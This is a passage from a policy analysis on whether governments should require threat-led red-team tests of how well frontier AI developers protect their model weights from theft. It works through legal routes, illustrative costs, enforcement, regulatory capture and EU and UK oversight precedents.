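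A contract can go further than guidance, because a developer can agree to almost anything. Under the accord, a developer could hire an auditor that brings in a red team. The federal government could also refuse to buy AI services from a developer that hadn't had a test, much as Banerjee and Aarne propose for companies with large federal contracts. This would not affect a developer that sold nothing to the government.

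Only a new law could give a public authority the power to order the test, approve its scope and read the full report. Some legislators are already considering outside checks. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers, and a Virginia law that tells officials to study a similar system. Either system could include threat-led tests if legislators decided that the effort was justified for so few companies. In the text that The Western Journal quotes, the companies that signed the accord accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

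| Rule or promise | What a threat-led test would add | How to add it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A covert attack by outsiders, with a set length and attacker, and full findings for the AI Office | Guidance for signatories; new law to make it compulsory |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Evidence of whether the published protections for weights work | Guidance, through a national standard; new law to make it compulsory |
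| California's SB 813, as introduced | An attack as a condition of certification | Contract between certifier and developer, once a law provides for certification |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Evidence of whether an intruder could get past the controls that the auditor checks | Contract with the auditor; new law to let the state see unredacted findings |
| Federal tests of hacking ability | An attack on the company that holds the model | Federal purchasing contracts, or new law |
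| Developers' own red team tests | An outside authority that approves the scope and reads the findings | Contract for a voluntary test; new law for a compulsory one |
| Embedded evaluators | Surprise, and testers who are skilled at breaking in | Contract |
| White House accord | A check on theft of weights as well as on model behaviour | Contract with the external auditor, or guidance that the signatories write together |

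## Is a special testing regime justified for a handful of companies?

A special testing regime can be justified for only about six companies, though the small number is a good reason to keep it small. On illustrative figures, testing six developers every year would cost about $23 million including supervision, which is little compared with the damage a stolen model could do. The regime would not be justified if developers didn't fix the weaknesses the tests found, and it would be much harder to justify if something cheaper would lead them to find and fix the same ones.

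To be proportionate, the regime has to make theft less likely, do so better than a lighter measure would, and be worth its cost.

### Would the tests make theft less likely?

A test lowers the risk of theft only if the red team finds an attack path that a real attacker would have used and the developer closes it first. Companies that assess their own security tend to overrate it, which is the best evidence, though indirect, that outside testers help.

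Mitch and colleagues give two examples from American security rules. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care providers and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors had also vouched for their own compliance, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Automated checks can also be wrong. Some of the scanners used to check companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

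Even so, tests may not make thefts rarer. The audits showed that outsiders find problems, but not that fewer break-ins followed. Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which security regimes work best, because too little data on companies' security is public. Published accounts of threat-led tests in the financial sector contain no before-and-after figures.

Testing can reduce the risk of theft, but nobody knows by how much. The reduction depends on how much of the risk red teams find and how much of that developers fix in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that six developers together face a 4 per cent chance each year that somebody steals a frontier model. If red teams find the paths responsible for 30 per cent of that risk and developers close half of those paths in time, the chance of a theft falls by 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 percentage points. If developers close none of them, it doesn't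 fall at all.

### Would a lighter measure do as well?

The lightest option is to leave security testing to the developers. Their model weights are their chief asset, so they have a reason to protect them, and they have the money and engineers to do it. Several have published security frameworks, and OpenAI has already hired an outside company to attack its live systems. A legal duty might add little except paperwork for a developer that already does this.

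A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Mitch and colleagues expect the public to bear most of it, and compare AI with chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where a security failure can hurt people who have no dealings with the owner. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, also argues that the risks spread widely while the rewards stay concentrated.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A $3.4 million test pays for the developer only if it cuts the chance of a theft by at least 0.34 percentage points. For society as a whole, a cut of 0.034 points is enough. If the cut falls between those two figures, a developer acting in its own interest would turn down a test that was worth its price to society. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to improve its security may fall behind one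 that doesn't.

This argument shows that developers will probably spend too little on security, but not that compulsory red team attacks are the right remedy. Mitch and colleagues describe four models of government involvement, and only one includes compulsory attacks.

| Model | Who has to take part | How outsiders check security | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Inspections, incident reports and, at the top tier, government penetration tests | High | High |
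| Approval for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Third-party audits and vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Third-party audits and vulnerability scans | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Government red teams, if the developer invites them | Low | None |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, informed by case studies of other industries and 17 interviews. Few of the interviews were with people working at AI developers at the time.

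Approval for federal use is the most attractive of the lighter options because it needs no new law and developers want the contracts. But agencies already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, and that approval doesn't apply every security control to the systems on which the companies develop their models. A regime based on federal approval would have to cover those systems too, and the stricter it became, the more tempted developers would be to give up government work.

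Industry certification has a discouraging precedent. For years a trade body ran voluntary reliability and security standards for the American electricity grid, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The body itself asked for legal backing, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise companies that didn't comply.

Voluntary schemes also tend to attract the companies that need them least. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of having a model stolen, and a sixth, which refuses all tests, has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 14.4 per cent. Halving the risk at all five willing developers lowers it to 12.2 per cent, whereas halving it at the sixth alone lowers it to 9.7 per cent. A thief who would settle for any frontier model will also look for the developer with the weakest security.

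A threat-led test is a light measure in one respect, because the authority only has to find out whether somebody can steal the model weights, not tell engineers how to protect them. This suits the approach that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends, in which governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI and closely monitor how developers apply them. The paper argues that safety practices are immature and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules, though they can judge whether a company's practices are adequate.

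Threat-led testing is also milder than licensing, because a test does not by itself stop a developer from training or releasing a model. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, which copies the way the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, a developer would need permission before training any model above a large compute threshold, and again before releasing it.

A government could still try voluntary testing first. If every developer accepted a test whose scope outsiders had approved, and then fixed what the red team found, a legal duty would be hard to justify. If even one of the six refused, the government would have reason to reconsider imposing one.

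### An illustrative budget

A test authority employing ten people at $300,000 each, including offices and equipment, would cost $3 million a year however many tests it supervised. If six developers were each tested every three years, there would be two tests a year, at a fixed cost of $1.5 million per test. Testing each developer every year would reduce that to $0.5 million.

Opponents of a special regime can fairly point out that supervision costs far less per test in finance. The earlier estimate was that 31 staff could supervise 67 bank tests a year, which comes to about $140,000 per test at the same $300,000 per staff member. If the AI regime covered only three companies on a three-year cycle, taxpayers or developers would pay $3 million in salaries each year to supervise a single $3.4 million test.

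The total is still small. Six yearly tests at $3.4 million each cost $20.4 million, and the authority's ten staff add $3 million, for a total of $23.4 million. If a theft would cause a $10 billion loss, the regime breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of such a loss across all six developers by 0.23 percentage points. Doubling the staff to twenty would raise that figure only to 0.26. The fixed cost is therefore a minor objection if tests are yearly.

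The budget omits some costs. If threat intelligence and management raised the outside fees to $4.3 million per test, and each developer spent another $1 million on its own staff time, the total would be $34.8 million and the break-even cut would be 0.35 points. This total excludes the cost of repairs.

Whether a reduction of 0.23 percentage points is achievable depends on the initial risk. If the six developers together face a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, the tests have to remove about a twentieth of that risk, which seems achievable. If the chance is 0.3 per cent, they have to remove more than three-quarters of it, which doesn't seem achievable.

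### Losses and repairs

The $10 billion loss is ten times the one used to work out the test interval, to allow for harm to people outside the company. The evidence for it is no stronger than for the smaller figure. A theft may also do much less damage than people fear, for instance if the thief only studies the model. If one theft in ten led to a $10 billion loss and the other nine did no harm, the tests would have to cut the chance of theft by 2.3 percentage points.

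The table shows how much of the yearly risk must come from the attack paths red teams find if the $23.4 million regime is to break even.

| Loss from a theft | All findings repaired in time | Half repaired | A quarter repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.3 points | 4.7 points | 9.4 points |
| $10 billion | 0.23 points | 0.47 points | 0.94 points |
| $100 billion | 0.023 points | 0.047 points | 0.094 points |

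If a theft would cost $1 billion and developers would repair a quarter of the findings, the regime is justified only if thefts are very likely. At $100 billion, it is justified even if developers never make most of the repairs. Much of the disagreement about testing is therefore about how dangerous a stolen model would be, which red teams cannot determine.

A test authority can insist on repairs, though it can't change what a theft would cost. Raising the share of failures that are repaired from a quarter to all of them strengthens the case for testing as much as a fourfold increase in the assumed loss. Under the strictest model that Mitch and colleagues describe, the regulator would set repair deadlines of, for example, 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, and would discuss progress with the developer every month. It would fine developers that missed the deadlines.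 For the worst violations, fines might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt training or deployment.

A developer with $35 billion in revenue, the lower estimate for Anthropic, wouldn't reach the cap on fines for 138 days. One with $500 million would reach it immediately, so further delay would cost it nothing more. A laboratory without any sales would have a cap of zero. A fixed minimum would solve the last problem.

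### Drawbacks of a small sector

An agency that regulates only six companies may come to share their point of view. Its test managers would deal with the same few security chiefs year after year, and any of the companies could probably hire those managers at double their pay. Economists call the result regulatory capture. It can happen without corruption, for example if a manager agrees too often that a weak system is out of scope.

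Overseeing only a few companies has advantages too. More than a million organisations have to follow the US rules on health records, and at one point the government had only 60 people to investigate them, or one for every 17,000. Mitch and colleagues expect that the small number of frontier developers would allow more direct and tailored oversight. In other industries, auditors often report a gap and also help the company work out how to close it, which requires them to work fairly closely with the company.

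The best safeguard is to keep the staff who help developers through a test out of enforcement decisions. In the strictest of the four models, a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, oversees major enforcement decisions. Test managers would then not have to decide whether to fine a developer they work with regularly. A rule against staff joining a developer within two years of leaving the authority would also help, though it would make recruiting harder.

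It is also hard to publish lessons from six companies without revealing which one they came from. A weakness in how a developer uses Google's chips, for example, could have come from only two or three of them. In October 2023 the NSA and CISA published a list of ten common security mistakes, but they could draw on tests of many large organisations. An authority that also tested power companies could combine its findings in the same way, so that a warning about old passwords would not identify any one company. It would have to share weaknesses specific to AI privately with the other developers, preferably after the affected developer had fixed them.

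A special testing regime would partly duplicate existing financial oversight. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host frontier models, and financial authorities in the EU and the UK already oversee their cloud services. A new authority might request the same documents and run test attacks on the same data centres. But the UK oversight covers only services that the financial sector uses, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). An examiner who checks whether a bank's payments would survive an outage has no reason to ask who can copy a model. Authorities could still share results. If four developers used the same cloud company, one $200,000 test of that company would replace four and save $600,000.

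### Compute tiers and smaller developers

Rules written for the largest companies can hurt small ones. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the security rules for American defence contracts a barrier, and that some avoid defence work altogether. Few of these businesses have their own security team.

To prevent this, the strictest model sorts developers into three tiers by training compute. The thresholds are only examples. The costs in the table are a separate estimate that assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs $2 an hour.

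| Tier | Training compute, in operations | Approximate computing cost | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $140 million | A security plan against state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | $140,000 to $140 million | A security plan that meets basic standards, yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Less than $140,000 | Registration, basic standards, self-certification |

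Tier 2 covers a very wide range of companies. A company that spent $150,000 on one training run would need a yearly audit, which could cost a noticeable fraction of what the run cost. Tier 3 would require even smaller developers to register their models. These tiers account for much of the burden on small companies, and a regime meant only to test the best-known targets for theft could drop both.

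Tier 1 causes fewer problems today. For a start-up whose only training run cost $140 million, a yearly test, including its share of the authority's staff costs, would add 2.8 per cent to that sum. But computing is getting cheaper. If its price fell by 30 per cent a year, a run at the Tier 1 threshold would cost less than $25 million after five years, and the regime would cover companies it was not designed for. Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because they allow a dangerous model to be trained with less compute than the threshold. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of compute as a filter among the five main difficulties of its own scheme.

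A very small developer would be hard to test in the usual way. If it has four security staff, the same people may be on both the control team, which manages the test, and the blue team, which isn't supposed to know about it. A shorter, announced test that started on the server holding the weights would suit it better. Exempting it completely would be risky, because having few staff doesn't make its weights less attractive to thieves.

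Opponents also worry that strict rules would slow American developers while competitors in China carried on. Mitch and colleagues take the concern seriously. It applies most strongly to rules that delay a launch or prescribe how engineers must work, and much less to a test that does neither. A successful theft could also give a competitor the finished model, which would shrink the American developer's lead more than a few months of red-teaming would.

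### Regimes for four firms and for nineteen

Lawmakers have already created regimes that cover very few companies. The EU and the UK both worry that thousands of banks and insurers depend on a handful of technology suppliers, whose failure would affect all those firms at once.

The EU's regime covers 19 suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025). The EU's three financial agencies named them on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the agencies collected financial firms' records of their technology contracts, assessed how important and how replaceable each supplier was, and gave the suppliers on the provisional list a chance to object.

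The UK's regime is smaller still. The Treasury has designated four companies, the local or regional arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives their full names). It can add more, with no legal limit on the number.

Neither the EU nor the UK created a new agency. In the EU, one of the three existing agencies leads oversight of each supplier. According to EIOPA, the insurance and pensions agency, a joint directorate coordinates the work, and staff from national authorities join the examination teams. In the UK, a 2023 law gave the Bank of England and two other financial regulators the power to make rules for the designated companies, demand information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024).

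The EU also charges suppliers for this oversight. The fee depends on the cost of oversight and on each supplier's turnover from financial firms, with a minimum of €50,000 a year, according to GRIP's *DORA critical third-party oversight fee calculation rules published*. Together, the 19 suppliers would therefore pay at least €950,000 a year. The fee shows that legislators were willing to spread fixed costs over a short list of very large companies.

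These precedents answer the objection that a regime for so few firms would be improper or unheard of, but both are too new to show that such a regime works. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025) planned the first complete cycle of oversight for 2026, with a yearly plan for each supplier. The UK regulators began oversight only on 13 July 2026. The EU agencies also assess how well suppliers manage their risks, which is closer to an audit than to a covert attack.

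The method of choosing companies may be the most useful thing to copy. There are perhaps a dozen plausible candidates, so an authority could examine each one and designate those whose model weights were most worth stealing. It could use a training-compute threshold to draw up the list of candidates, but not to make the final decision. A start-up that had crossed the threshold with a harmless model could then argue against being designated.

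### A small unit in an existing agency

On the same assumptions as for banks, supervising six tests a year would take about three full-time staff. A three-year cycle would mean two tests a year and need about one. The rest of a ten-person authority would have to track repairs, prepare scenarios and guard the reports, and in a quiet year some might have little to do. A manager who saw only two tests a year would also learn slowly.

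A unit of four inside an existing agency makes more sense. It would cost $1.2 million a year and cut the total for six yearly tests from $23.4 million to $21.6 million. That saving is modest, but more importantly, the four could work on other tests between those of AI developers, borrow lawyers and investigators when needed, and hand a developer over to a colleague before the relationship became too comfortable.

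In the United States, the obvious homes for such a unit are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and CISA. The Center understands AI and already evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. In their strictest model, Mitch and colleagues would make it the regulator, but developers might cooperate less freely with an evaluator that could also fine them. CISA knows how to attack networks and already tests private organisations, so it is the better choice for this job, provided that its recovery from the staff cuts of 2025 lasts. In the EU, the natural place would be the AI Office, which already receives developers' security reports.

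A security programme can be neglected even when an existing agency runs it. CISA used to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants, but the programme's guidance on cyber security had gone more than a decade without an update. In 2023 the law authorising the programme expired, and CISA lost the power to enforce the standards. A testing unit for AI developers would need a permanent legal basis, or at least a renewal date that Congress couldn't easily miss.

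Compulsory testing could also take years to begin. The UK passed its law in 2023 and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bound nobody until the first designations eighteen months later, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). If an AI regime took as long, a frontier developer might release forty models after the law passed and before the first compulsory test. In the meantime, the unit could supervise voluntary tests and record how many of the findings each developer fixed.
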